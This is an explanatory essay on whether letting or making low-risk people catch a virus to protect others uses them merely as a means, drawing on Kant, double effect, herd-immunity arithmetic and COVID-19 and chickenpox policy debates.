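# Using people merely as a means: is it wrong to infect low-risk people for the benefit of others?

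## What does it mean to use a person merely as a means, and how could infection be an example?

In moral philosophy, to treat a person merely as a means is to use them in a way that is morally wrong. The idea comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who held that nobody may ever do it. It has since appeared in arguments about medical research, criminal punishment and surrogate motherhood, and in the everyday complaint that someone is "just using" someone else.

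The idea of using people merely as a means might also apply to the control of epidemics. COVID-19 killed mainly the old and the already ill, and in 2020 some officials and scientists wanted it to spread among low-risk people, whose chance of death or serious illness from infection is small but not zero. They thought that once enough of these people had recovered and become immune, the virus would run out of people to infect and stop reaching those it could kill. The people who caught it would have served a purpose that was largely someone else's. Whether that amounts to using them merely as a means depends on what the phrase covers, and Kant wrote very little to explain it.

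### The Formula of Humanity

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguishes things from persons. A thing has worth only relative to what somebody wants from it, so people may use it as a means to whatever they like. A person is a rational being, and Kant holds that the worth of such a being does not depend on anyone's wanting it. He later says that things have a price, which means an equivalent can replace them, while persons have a dignity, which has no equivalent.

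From this he draws the command that philosophers now call the Formula of Humanity: use humanity, in your own person and in everyone else's, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". (Other translations have "treat" for "use".) He uses "humanity" to mean each person's rational nature, roughly the capacity to set ends and work out how to reach them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* explains that the formula is one of several ways he states what he takes to be the supreme principle of morality.

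Kant's main example is a false promise. A man who needs money borrows it and promises to repay it, knowing he never will. Kant says the lender "cannot possibly be in harmony with" this treatment and so cannot "contain in himself the end" of the borrower's action.

That remark contains two complaints. The first is about agreement. The borrower needs the lender to choose to hand over the money, and he gets that choice by hiding his intention to keep it. The lender believes he is deciding whether to make a loan, so he never gets the chance to accept or refuse what the borrower is actually doing. The second complaint is about ends. The borrower aims to get the money and keep it, and the lender can hardly share that aim, because part of making a loan is expecting the money back.

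The end that matters here is the immediate one. The borrower might want the money for cancer research, and the lender might support cancer research too, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the lender presumably cannot share the end of getting the money without repaying it. The same applies to infection. Hardly anyone objects to protecting the old and sick, so if Kant's rule condemns infecting the young for their sake, the problem must be the more immediate step of getting a virus into somebody's body.

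A person can be used merely as a means without being deceived. Kant says that attacks on people's freedom and property conflict with his principle even more clearly, and such attacks can be open, as in a mugging. He says little more about what "merely" means, and philosophers have developed rival accounts of it from these few lines. Pauline Kleingeld, who defends one of these accounts, concedes in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024) that the prohibition "has proven difficult to spell out with precision".

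### Using people without wronging them

The word "merely" is needed because people use each other all the time, usually without doing anything wrong. Waiters use customers to earn tips, and customers use waiters to get dinner. Professors use students to test their ideas, and students use professors to learn a subject.

Using someone, in this neutral sense, takes more than benefiting from them. A runner who enjoys a stranger's singing on her route benefits from him without using him. On one common account, a person uses another when she does something to or with him for a purpose and intends his presence or participation to help achieve it. The second condition excludes some cases of rough handling. An usher in a concert hall who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from the balcony does something to him for a purpose, but she doesn't use him. He was only in her way, and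 she would have reached the child sooner if his seat had been empty.

Suppose two diners order the same meal from the same waiter. One pays, but the other has planned from the start to leave without paying. The waiter does the same work for both, but only the second diner repeats the false promise. The difference between using someone and merely using him therefore has something to do with the terms on which he helps, not how much he helps. Rival accounts differ on what those terms must be.

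An action can also be wrong even if it uses no one merely as a means. On Kant's view, someone who shows contempt for a man without using him for anything still fails to treat him as an end. Similarly, a policy that uses no one merely as a means could still be reckless, unfair or cruel.

### A limit on doing good

For Kantians, the rule against using people merely as a means is a moral constraint, a limit on what anyone may do to people even when crossing it would produce more good overall. The standard example is a surgeon, and its best-known form comes from *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985). Five patients will die today without transplants: two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has just come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks if he will give up his organs, and he answers, "Sorry. I deeply sympathize,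 but no." If she cuts him up anyway, five people live and one dies. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate.

That answer is awkward for act consequentialists, who hold that if more survivors is the greater good, it is always right to bring it about. Kamm (2024), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, presents the transplant case as support for those who deny this. They can still accept that consequences matter.

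Thomson also considers a harder version of the case, in which the five are dying because the surgeon herself carelessly gave them the wrong drug last autumn. Thomson thinks she still may not operate, even though letting them die would make her responsible for five killings instead of one. If that is right, the constraint does not require people to minimize the number of killings they themselves commit. A government whose early mistakes let an epidemic spread is in a somewhat similar position. Its share of the blame gives it a strong reason to rescue people, but may not expand what it is permitted to do to others in order to rescue them.

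Thomson notes that Kant's phrase fits the operating theatre case almost literally, because the surgeon uses the young man's body to save the five without the young man's consent. She then asks what exactly it is to use a person, and why it is wrong, and says these questions "do not have obvious answers".

The surgeon in the transplant case needs the young man's organs, and a plan to protect the old through the immunity of the young similarly depends on young people's immune systems. But the donor is certain to die and gets nothing from the operation, whereas most low-risk people recover from infection and usually gain some immunity. They might also have caught the virus anyway, and nobody can say beforehand which few of them will die. These differences make the harm smaller or spread it differently, but it is less clear that they change whether anyone is using the people who are infected.

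### Six cases

"Infecting low-risk people" can describe very different conduct. Take a new virus that seldom harms healthy people under forty and often kills people over eighty, at a time when there is no vaccine. Infections among the young can come about through someone's choice, or in spite of it, in at least six ways:

1. A government tries to stop infections and fails.
2. A government lifts its restrictions for other reasons, say to reopen schools and shops. It foresees more infections and regrets them.
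3. A government lifts its restrictions for those same reasons and foresees the same infections, but it welcomes the ones among low-risk people, because their immunity will protect others.
4. A government chooses its policy so that low-risk people become infected. It might keep students on campus because they will pass the virus around.
5. Someone infects people who have agreed to it, such as volunteers in a medical trial.
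6. Someone infects people who have not agreed to it.

Cases 2, 3 and 4 may look identical to an observer, because the schools open on the same day and the same people fall ill. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that, by luck, nobody catches the virus after the reopening. In case 2 the government is relieved. In case 3 it has achieved its aim but missed a bonus it had hoped for, while in case 4 its policy has failed.

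Some people doubt that such differences matter much. BMJ's *Herd immunity and lifting lockdowns* (2020) compares lifting a lockdown with pursuing herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that an epidemic shrinks. The article argues that people will die under either policy, and that neither policy needs their deaths in order to work. So a principle that treats harm as easier to justify when it is only a side effect will excuse both policies or neither. This is true of the deaths but less clearly true of the infections, since herd immunity by natural spread needs people to catch the virus and reopening a school does not. Whether the principle distinguishes the policies therefore depends largely on whether it is applied to the deaths or the infections.

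In December 2020 the Democratic majority staff of the US House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published emails by Paul Alexander, a senior adviser in the federal health department, in its *Supplemental Memorandum on Investigation into Political Interference with Coronavirus Response* (2020). In under two weeks, Alexander wrote emails that fit cases 2, 3 and 4. On June 24 he wrote, "We always knew as you relax and open up, cases will rise", which is the foresight of case 2, with no sign of regret or pleasure. On June 30 he wrote that spread among the young and healthy "was not the intended strategy" but was "contributing positively at some level", which is close to a definition of case 3. In early July he described case 4 when he wrote of people with "zero to little risk", from infants to the healthy middle-aged: "we use them to develop herd…we want them infected".

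The emails show what one adviser wanted, but they do not establish the government's aim, and the memorandum describes only a "serious possibility" that key officials pursued such a policy. Alex Azar, the health secretary, told the committee that herd immunity was not the strategy and that the mission was to "keep coronavirus cases down to the lowest level possible". If he was right, the United States was in case 1, at least by its official aim. People in a government can support the same measure for different reasons, so even with the documents it may be hard to say which case a country was in.

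Chickenpox is a less conspicuous example that lasted much longer. The virus stays in the body and can return later in life as shingles, a painful rash. Some scientists thought that contact with infected children boosted adults' immunity and so helped prevent shingles. In 2009, the committee that advises the British government on vaccines declined to recommend vaccinating children against chickenpox (JCVI, 2023). Its models predicted that the programme would become worthwhile only after 80 to 100 years, mainly because shingles would rise among middle-aged adults once fewer children were ill. The committee changed its mind in 2023 because American data had not shown the predicted rise, and the boost now seemed to last about three years, compared with an earlier estimate of up to twenty. England began offering the vaccine to young children in January 2026 (Mersey Care, 2026).

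Nothing in that history suggests that the committee wanted children to be ill. But the expected benefit to adults was a large part of the reason for not preventing the children's illness, which puts the 2009 decision somewhere between case 3 and case 4. The review article *Live Attenuated Varicella Vaccine* describes the underlying idea as a reversal of the accepted ethical view that adults should protect defenceless children.

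The same committee faced the same suspicion over COVID-19. In its May 2021 minutes, it considered a future without childhood vaccination, in which the virus circulating among children "could therefore periodically boost immunity in adults". Critics read this as a plan to use children to protect adults. A member replied that nobody should interpret it as "using children to infect and naturally boost adults", according to The Independent's *JCVI discussed herd immunity among children before not endorsing jab rollout*. Both sides seem to have accepted that using children this way would be bad. They disagreed over whether noticing and recording a benefit already amounts to using anyone.

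In cases 5 and 6 the aim is not in doubt, because somebody sets out to infect particular people. The cases differ in whether those people agree. Some conduct doesn't fit neatly into either case. At a "pox party", the subject of *How to hold an ethical pox party*, parents expose their children to a contagious child so that they catch chickenpox early and avoid a worse illness later. A small child cannot meaningfully agree to this, which points to case 6, but the purpose is the child's own good, so the worry about serving other people's purposes mostly doesn't apply. Case 4 can also become more like case 6 when people have less choice about being exposed. A child legally required to attend school has much less say than a student who can stay away from a party if they dislike the odds.

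### Three questions

Judging any of the six cases requires first deciding whether anyone uses the infected people at all. If a government only foresees their infections, they may be more like the spectator in the usher's path than the young man in the clinic. The policy could still be wrong, but the objection to it would have to rest on something other than the rule about means.

Even if someone uses the people he infects, he may not be using them merely as a means. Customers use waiters without wronging them, and perhaps researchers use a volunteer in a trial in the same way. But the volunteer's agreement may not be enough, or a government may not need people's agreement under certain conditions.

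Kant held that it is always wrong to use people merely as a means. Samuel Kerstein, a philosopher who has written at length on the rule, holds that such treatment always counts against an action but that other considerations can sometimes outweigh it. This departure from Kant troubled his reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the surgeon's case, five lives were weighed against one, but in an epidemic hundreds of thousands of lives can be at stake.

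## How would infecting low-risk people protect others, and who has proposed it?

Herd immunity works because immune people don't pass the virus on. Vaccines can make people immune at little risk, but without a vaccine, people can become immune only by being infected. The reasoning behind the policies in cases 3 and 4 is that if a great many people are going to catch the virus anyway, it is better for them to be people who are likely to survive it.

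### The arithmetic of herd immunity

The number of infections needed depends on the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Suppose R0 is 1.5. Once a third of the population is immune, a third of the contacts that would have passed on the virus no longer do so, and each case infects only one other person on average. If more people are immune, the epidemic shrinks. The general formula for this herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/R0. An R0 of 2.5 gives a threshold of 60%, roughly what standard models implied for the original strain of COVID-19.

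An unchecked epidemic doesn't stop at the threshold, because that is when it peaks. A great many people are infectious at that moment, and although each of them goes on to infect fewer than one other person on average, together they still infect a lot of people. The share of the population that has caught the virus by the end, r, satisfies the equation

r = 1 − exp(−R0·r)

If a share r of the population catches the virus and each of these people makes R0 infectious contacts, the average person receives R0·r such contacts over the whole epidemic. If the contacts fall at random, the chance of receiving none is exp(−R0·r). The people who receive none escape infection, so 1 − r = exp(−R0·r). For an R0 of 1.5, the solution is an r of about 58%, although 33% would have been enough to make the epidemic start shrinking. Epidemiologists call the difference overshoot. For an R0 of 2.5, an unchecked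 epidemic infects about 89%.

In *Ethical dilemma arises from optimizing interventions for epidemics in heterogeneous populations*, Kollepara, Chisholm and colleagues (2024) worked out how a government could avoid the overshoot. They used an SIR model, in which everyone is susceptible, infected or recovered, and people who recover stay immune. In the simplest version, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The government reduces transmission by some fraction c early in the epidemic, holds it there until almost no infections remain, and then lifts its measures.

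If the measures are too weak, some overshoot remains. If they are too strong, they keep infections down for a while but leave so many people susceptible that the virus comes back when they end. The fewest people catch it in the long run if the epidemic burns out exactly at the threshold. Putting the reduced reproduction number R0(1 − c) into the equation above, and setting r to 1 − 1/R0, gives the best reduction:

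c = 1 − ln R0/(R0 − 1)

For an R0 of 1.5, a fairly mild cut in transmission of about 19% would bring total infections down from 58% of the population to 33%. Delay increases the cut needed, which rises to 72% in the same example for the longest delay simulated.

In this simple model, everyone's chance of catching the virus falls, so nobody has grounds to complain of being infected for others. That changes once the population contains different groups.

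### When the best plan infects more of some people

People don't mix at random, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to some than to others. Kollepara and colleagues therefore added survey data on contacts between six age groups in the Netherlands, along with rough fatality rates by age from three pandemics. With several groups, there is no longer a single threshold, because infinitely many distributions of immunity across them will stop the epidemic. The researchers looked for the one with the fewest deaths.

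They found that the best outcome overall can require more infections in some groups than if the government had done nothing. A simplified calculation shows how, assuming that R0 is 1.3 and, as before, that everyone mixes evenly. An unchecked epidemic would infect about 42% of every age group, while the herd immunity threshold is only 23%. People under 20 make up 26% of the Dutch population in the data. If the virus somehow stayed among them, the whole country would reach the threshold once 89% of them had caught it, without anyone older being infected. Since COVID-19 very rarely kills people under 20, this would prevent nearly all the deaths, but it would also more than double a teenager's chance of infection, from about 42% to 89%.

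The Dutch contact data give a more complicated picture of the same kind. With COVID-19's fatality rates, children aged 6 to 12 are the first to face extra infections as R0 rises. Teenagers come next, then children under 6, then adults aged 20 to 39, which is also the order of their fatality rates, starting from the lowest. To measure how severe the dilemma is, Kollepara and colleagues divided the infections that the policy adds in some groups by those it prevents in others, and did the same for deaths. The worst ratios all occur when R0 is about 1.3:

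| Pandemic | Infections caused per infection prevented | Deaths caused per death prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 | 0.55 | 0.0025 |
| 2009 influenza | 0.44 | 0.045 |
| 1918 influenza | 0.47 | 0.12 |

The policies each cause roughly one new infection for every two they prevent, but their death ratios differ greatly. The COVID-19 policy causes one death for every 400 it prevents, while the 1918 policy causes one for every eight or so, because the 1918 virus was also dangerous to the young. The 2009 policy's death ratio is equally bad at an R0 of 2.25. When the researchers minimized infections instead of deaths, the dilemma disappeared for most values of R0.

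An R0 of 1.3 is well below that of the original COVID-19 strain. When R0 is high, an unchecked epidemic infects almost everyone, so deliberately infecting the young can add few infections among them. In early 2020, most of the low-risk people such a plan would have infected would also have caught the virus if governments had imposed no restrictions. But governments could impose restrictions, and the plan would have led to many more infections than restrictions would have.

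Kollepara and colleagues liken the choice to the trolley problem and contrast it with deciding who gets a scarce vaccine first. Vaccinating the old first leaves the young less protected than they could have been, but no more likely to fall ill than if there were no vaccine, whereas deliberately redistributing infections makes some people more likely to fall ill. The researchers also worry that a government might find it convenient to let infections rise in a group with little political power. In their model, a government that refuses to redistribute infections can still reach herd immunity by reducing transmission in every group, though more people die overall than under the optimal plan.

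They say their results are not policy advice. They used deaths per reported case as a stand-in for the risk of death from each infection, and they describe the results that rely on these fatality rates as illustrations.

### A million infections

Kollepara and colleagues put the COVID-19 fatality rate at 0.0214% (about one in 4,700) for people aged 20 to 39 and 2.952% (about one in 34) for people over 60.

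If a policy caused a million extra infections among people aged 20 to 39, about 214 of them would die. If their immunity prevented 100,000 infections among people over 60 (an assumption, not a result of the model), about 2,952 older people would survive who would otherwise have died. The policy would then prevent 2,738 more deaths than it caused. Each young person's death would have to count as much as nearly fourteen older people's deaths for the harm to equal the benefit.

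The policy in the example would save lives overall even if it prevented far fewer than 100,000 infections among the over-60s, since preventing about 7,250 would avert as many deaths as the million infections would cause. Anyone who thinks the policy is wrong even when it prevents 100,000 needs an objection that doesn't depend on the number of deaths, which the Kantian rule might supply.

### Britain in March 2020

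The best-known dispute over whether a government wanted infections began in Britain. On 12 March 2020 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, said that stopping everyone from catching the virus was impossible and "also actually not desirable because you want some immunity in the population", as quoted in the BBC's *Coronavirus*. On the radio the next morning he said the aim was to "reduce the peak, broaden the peak, not suppress it completely". He said they also aimed "to build up some kind of herd immunity", since most people would have only a mild illness, while protecting the most vulnerable.

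His advisory group, SAGE, met that same day. According to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), its members agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely "will cause a second peak". The worry was that a country might leave the spring with hardly any immunity and then face a larger wave in winter, when hospitals are already busy. Immunity can slow a later wave even if it stays far below the threshold. In *Qualified immunity*, the mathematician Oliver Johnson (writing as bristoliver) estimates that without the roughly 10% immunity Britain gained in its first wave, the second would have grown about 10% faster every five days. Over two months, that compounds to roughly three times as many daily infections.

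bristoliver estimates that reaching herd immunity would have killed about 280,000 people in Britain. This assumes that 60% of the 67 million population would be infected, evenly across ages, and that 0.7% of those infected would die. Infections beyond that 60% could have added perhaps a third to the deaths, and overwhelmed hospitals could have added still more. Partly because Vallance must have known this, bristoliver thinks he misspoke on the radio and meant to say "some kind of immunity". But bristoliver also points out that the official strategy encouraged people at risk to take extra precautions even before the lockdown, which would steer infections towards everyone else.

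Vallance later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he regretted the phrase and that people had wrongly taken it to imply a wish to let the virus spread unchecked, according to The Irish Times' *Former scientific advisor Patrick Vallance regrets using term ‘herd immunity’* (2023). Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, called herd immunity "a clearly ridiculous goal of policy" and said that vaccination was the only rational way to aim for it, in evidence quoted in The Independent's *Anti-lockdown proposal in favour of herd immunity ‘flawed at multiple levels’*. In his written statement to the Inquiry (2024), he explained that modellers had to discuss immunity because it affects the course of an epidemic, but that this did not make it an aim of policy.

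Ministers repeatedly denied seeking herd immunity, but in 2021 a cross-party group of MPs found that the government's early policy had "amounted in practice" to pursuing it, The Independent reported. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's adviser during that early period, was still saying in November 2025 that experts had advised against serious restrictions because the country would reach "natural herd immunity" by September 2020, according to the BBC. An analysis in the New Statesman called herd immunity "a secondary objective rather than a core strategy".

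Cummings was responding to the Inquiry's report on political decision-making, published that month. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the government's initial approach as slowing the spread of the virus and does not mention herd immunity. It criticises the government for acting too late. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated, and that merely slowing the spread would risk overwhelming hospitals. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown of 23 March should have come a week earlier, and that modelling suggests this would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July.

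The MPs' finding is about the policy's effects and the ministers' denials are about its purpose, so they conflict less than they seem to. SAGE's fear of a second peak doesn't settle what the purpose was. A government that rejects full suppression because it thinks suppression cannot last may regret every infection, as in case 2. If it rejects suppression because it wants the first wave to make people immune, it is much closer to case 4. Vallance's words on 12 March suggest that immunity was at least welcome.

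### The Great Barrington Declaration

Seven months later, on 4 October 2020, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard openly argued for spread among low-risk people in the *Great Barrington Declaration*. It had some 937,000 signatures by August 2023, according to its website. They began with the harm from lockdowns, including missed cancer screenings, fewer childhood vaccinations and worse mental health, and called keeping students out of school "a grave injustice". They also argued that every population eventually reaches herd immunity, with or without a vaccine, so the goal should be to "minimize mortality and social harm until we reach herd immunity".

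Their proposal, called Focused Protection, was to let people at minimal risk of death live normally "to build up immunity to the virus through natural infection", while better protecting people at high risk. Schools, restaurants and workplaces would open. Care homes would employ staff who were already immune and would test visitors often, and retired people would have groceries delivered. The vulnerable would then benefit from the immunity of everyone else.

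The authors have denied that infection was the aim. They say every epidemic ends in herd immunity, whatever the policy, so calling their plan a herd immunity strategy makes as little sense as calling a pilot's way of landing a plane a gravity strategy. Parts of the text support them. The Declaration asks everyone to wash their hands and stay at home when ill, which would work against a plan to infect the young. Its objections to lockdown would also justify reopening schools even if no student ever fell ill. On this reading, the Declaration belongs in case 3.

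The phrase "to build up immunity" is the difficulty, because it makes low-risk people's immunity, acquired through infection, a purpose of letting them live normally. The pilot comparison doesn't quite remove the problem. A pilot can make use of gravity without having chosen it, but even if the total number of infections were inevitable, the three authors were still proposing to influence who was infected. The text can therefore be read as closer to case 4, though the authors and their many signatories may not all have had the same purpose in mind.

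The Declaration drew strong criticism. About a week later Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, called using herd immunity to respond to a pandemic "scientifically and ethically problematic". He said that societies achieve herd immunity by protecting people from a virus, not by exposing them to it. Whitty called the Declaration's approach "scientifically weak, operationally impractical and ethically difficult" in his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. A few writers suggested infecting only volunteers, which would address some of the ethical objections but none of the scientific ones.

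### What has to be true for the plan to work

Whitty's first two complaints are about facts, and they matter to the moral argument because protecting others cannot justify an infection that protects nobody else.

Infecting low-risk people protects others only if recovery stops them passing the virus on, and for long enough to matter. Whitty points out that people often become immune to severe disease but can still catch the virus and spread it, so their immunity doesn't protect others. He adds that for most of the major diseases he has worked on, populations never reach full herd immunity. The SIR model doesn't account for reinfection, and Kollepara and colleagues note that it suits influenza and COVID-19 only while no new variants emerge.

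Fading immunity also increases the number of deaths. If 60% of a population must be immune and immunity lasts two years on average, about 30% of the population must catch the virus every year to stay at the threshold. The 214 deaths in the example of the million infections would then be only part of the total.

This premise was partly true, since COVID-19 infection did give people some protection. But reinfections became common, and new variants spread among people who were already immune to earlier ones. The Omicron variant, which was milder than earlier variants but spread far more easily, reached Britain in late 2021, after the vaccination campaign and several waves of infection. More than 30,000 people still died with COVID-19 there between November 2021 and June 2022, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

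The plan also requires keeping vulnerable people away from the virus while it spreads among everyone else. Whitty thought this attractive in theory but "entirely impractical" for a highly transmissible virus that people can catch from someone with no symptoms, especially if it had to continue year after year. According to bristoliver, only about 10% to 15% of people in Britain had immunity in October 2020, so care homes could not have switched to immune staff. The country was running around 300,000 tests a day, with results that took days, while care homes had about 750,000 workers and 440,000 residents, and the health service had another 1.3 million workers. bristoliver adds that even herd immunity outside would not have protected a care home full of people who had never had the virus, since it could still spread through the home once it got in.

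Leaks like these could quickly make the policy kill more people than it saves. In the million-infection example, this happens if the policy prevents, on balance, fewer than about 7,250 infections among people over 60. If the extra spread among the young infects more older people than young people's immunity later protects, the policy kills people in both groups. Kollepara and colleagues acknowledge that raising transmission in one group makes the virus more likely to reach the group in isolation.

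The premise that held up best was that young people were far less likely to die of COVID-19 than old people. The Declaration said that the old and infirm were more than a thousand times as likely to die as the young. By the rates in the Dutch study, people over 60 were about 138 times as likely to die as people aged 20 to 39, and the ratio comes near a thousand only when they are compared with people under 20. But some people who survive COVID-19 remain ill for months or years, even if their first illness was mild. If that happened to 1% of the million (a percentage chosen only for illustration), 10,000 people would have a lasting illness, in addition to the 214 who died. In early 2020 nobody could have known how common lasting illness would be.

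A government also cannot assume that the same people will be at low risk from the next virus. Hallett (2025), in the Inquiry's full report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, warns that the next pathogen may be most dangerous for another group. In the figures that Kollepara and colleagues use, for example, the 1918 influenza killed a larger share of cases aged 20 to 39 than of cases aged 40 to 59.

Finally, there must be no better way to protect the vulnerable. For a time, Australia, New Zealand and several other places eliminated the virus within their borders without anything close to herd immunity. The SIR model cannot represent this because its number of infections can become very small but never reaches zero. The case for early infection also became far weaker once effective vaccines existed. Britain approved its first in December 2020, two months after the Declaration. From then on, older people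 who had avoided the virus could gain immunity through vaccination, without they or younger people having to be infected.

That was harder to foresee in March 2020, when a vaccine might have taken years or never come. bristoliver argues that some Eastern European countries that suppressed their first wave ended up worse off overall than Britain, and he asks what the right strategy would have been if no vaccine had arrived in time. The Declaration said that waiting for one would do irreparable damage, above all to the poor. It is a little unfair to use hindsight to judge people who had to choose that spring, but less unfair to judge those writing in October that way, because several vaccines were already in large trials.

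COVID-19 was much less dangerous for the young than for the old, but shielding was unworkable on the necessary scale, immunity did not last as long as the plan required, and there were better alternatives. The policy was therefore wrong on almost any moral view, which makes the actual pandemic a poor test of Kant's rule. The million-infection example is a better test because we assume in it that the protection works. In that example, 214 people die who might otherwise have lived, and nearly 3,000 survive because others were infected.

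## Are infected people being used, or only put at risk?

A government that lets a virus spread among low-risk people puts them at risk, but it uses them only if it intends their presence or participation to help it achieve something. The philosophers T. M. Scanlon, Alexander Guerrero and Samuel Kerstein have each proposed a condition of this kind. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers and foresees that the blast will hurt bystanders doesn't need the bystanders for anything, so he doesn't use them, just as the usher didn't use the spectator she shoved out of her way.

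People can contribute without choosing to, or even knowing it. In two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a politician uses voters' fear of crime to win support for more police spending, and a doctor uses a vein from a patient's leg to repair her heart. A government could likewise use young people's immune systems to protect the old without telling anyone. But letting people catch a virus has several effects, including infection, illness, immunity and, for a few, death. The government might intend some of these and only foresee the others.

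### Does herd immunity need anyone to die?

The doctrine of double effect is the view that harm intended as a means is harder to justify than equal harm that is only foreseen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker if he aims only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. In the usual modern illustration, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die. Many people think only the tactical bomber may go ahead.

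The doctrine doesn't excuse every side effect. In its traditional form, it requires that the act not be wrong in itself, that the agent intend only the good effect, that the bad effect not be the means to the good one, and that the good be important enough to justify the bad. A doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he intends only to stop the pain, because relieving that pain doesn't justify the patient's death.

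The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci applied the doctrine to COVID-19 in the June 2020 BMJ article comparing the pursuit of herd immunity with lifting a lockdown. If at least 60% of a population must catch the virus and 1% of them die, herd immunity would kill 0.6% of the population, or about 2 million people in the United States. It can look as if the government sacrifices these people to save the rest, as the terror bomber would. Lifting a lockdown also leads to deaths, but only as a side effect. This difference would explain why almost everyone condemned herd immunity while most countries were lifting their lockdowns.

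Di Nucci thinks the explanation fails because herd immunity doesn't require the deaths either, so the doctrine can in principle justify both policies or neither, though in practice the size of the harms and benefits would still matter. He doesn't treat this as a defense of herd immunity. He distrusts the doctrine anyway, and he asks whether governments that imposed lockdowns to save lives can deny responsibility for the lives lost when they lift the lockdowns.

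He is right that the plan doesn't need the deaths, but the surgeon in the transplant case could say something similar. She needs the young man's heart, lungs and kidneys, and she would be glad if he survived without them. If it were enough that the plan doesn't need the death, the doctrine wouldn't rule out her operation either. So its defenders must explain why some harms count against an agent as if he intended them, even though his plan would work just as well without them.

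### How close is infection to harm?

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that even the terror bomber doesn't strictly need dead civilians, because his plan would work if they only seemed dead until the enemy surrendered. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes Philippa Foot's story about explorers trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man stuck in its mouth. They have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say they didn't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. She also admitted that defenders of the doctrine would have trouble saying where to draw the line.

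Chappell (2013), in *What Have I Done?*, argues that our shared understanding of what counts as doing something is a better guide than any theory of closeness. Blowing a man to pieces counts as killing him, even if the explorers describe it differently. Giving a healthy 25-year-old COVID-19 does not ordinarily count as killing him, since only about one in 4,700 infected people his age die, by the figures in the million-infection example. It does ordinarily count as infecting him, and often as making him ill.

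The infection itself raises no problem of closeness, because a plan for herd immunity through natural spread needs it. Infection is the step by which the government plans to get immunity, just as cutting out the organs is the step by which the surgeon plans to get a transplant. People intend the steps of their plans as well as the goals, so a minister who wants only the immunity and regrets the infection still intends the infection. The plan would work equally well if every infection were symptomless, so a case 4 government intends the infections but only foresees the illness and the deaths.

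Warren Quinn offered a version of double effect for situations like this. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) used the term direct agency for cases where an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement will serve his purpose, and that involvement harms them. The agent doesn't have to intend the harm, or anything close to it. In indirect agency, the agent either intends nothing for the victims or intends something that doesn't contribute to their harm. Quinn held that direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency, though it isn't always wrong. He gave the broadly Kantian reason that someone who harms through direct agency presumes that his victim is "available for one's purposes".

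On this account, Di Nucci's point about the deaths no longer makes the two policies equivalent. The terror bomber intends his bombs to explode among the civilians, and the case 4 government intends the virus to get into people's bodies. It doesn't matter whether either of them also needs anyone to die. A government that reopens schools for the sake of teaching doesn't intend anyone to be infected.

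Governments can use people in this way without giving anyone a virus. Quinn describes two groups of doctors who face a new, life-threatening disease and don't have enough resources to treat it properly. The first group treats the patients who are easiest to cure and leaves the stubborn cases because it can't help everyone. The second leaves the stubborn cases untreated in order to study how the disease develops. The same people may go without treatment in both cases, and neither group made them ill, but only the second group uses its patients. A government that withholds protection from students so that they will become immune is like the second group.

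### Small risks

Quinn's principle needs a limit, because people involve each other in slightly risky things all the time. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, imagines a man who asks his rich uncle to run out and roll up the car windows when it starts to rain. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike the uncle, and it does. The nephew deliberately involved his uncle in something useful and the uncle died as a result, but the nephew surely did nothing wrong.

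Quinn dealt with such cases by restricting his principle to actions that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended. That restriction might excuse many case 4 governments, because students probably have no right to have their campus closed. But McMahan then changes the story so that the nephew wants his inheritance and sends his uncle out hoping that lightning will strike. This request violates no more rights than the original, yet it seems much worse. Keeping a campus open so that students will infect each other looks objectionable for a similar reason, even if keeping it open for lectures would be fine.

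In McMahan's revised version of the doctrine, an intended effect is specially objectionable if it is itself bad for the person, or if the agent believes it will cause a significant harm or a high probability of one. The risk of death in the million-infection example, 214 in a million, is far greater than the uncle's risk from lightning, but it is not high. The illness is more likely to meet McMahan's condition, because it is bad for the person who has it and sometimes lasts for months or years.

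A small risk to each person can also add up to near-certain deaths in a large group. In *Health Policy and Innocent Threats*, Kamm (2024) illustrates this with someone diverting a runaway trolley from five people into a crowd of thousands, where it will kill one. The number of deaths is the same as if the trolley had been diverted towards a single person, but she thinks it may matter morally that each member of the crowd had so little chance of being killed. That seems right, and it makes a policy of infection easier to defend than the surgeon's operation.

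If the government intends a million people to become infected so that their immunity will protect others, it uses all million of them, including the 999,786 who survive. Their low risk of death affects how serious a complaint they have, but it doesn't imply that the government uses fewer people or uses them less.

### Help or obstacle?

Quinn drew a further distinction within direct agency. Some agents exploit their victims' presence, as the terror bomber does, since he could not frighten the enemy if the city were empty. Others remove an obstacle that their victims present. In craniotomy, an example Pruss (2020) uses to explain Quinn's theory, a doctor crushes a fetus's skull to get it through the birth canal and gains nothing from the fetus's being there. Quinn thought exploiting people was harder to justify than removing them as obstacles. A rough test is whether the agent would have been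 better or worse off if the victim had never been present.

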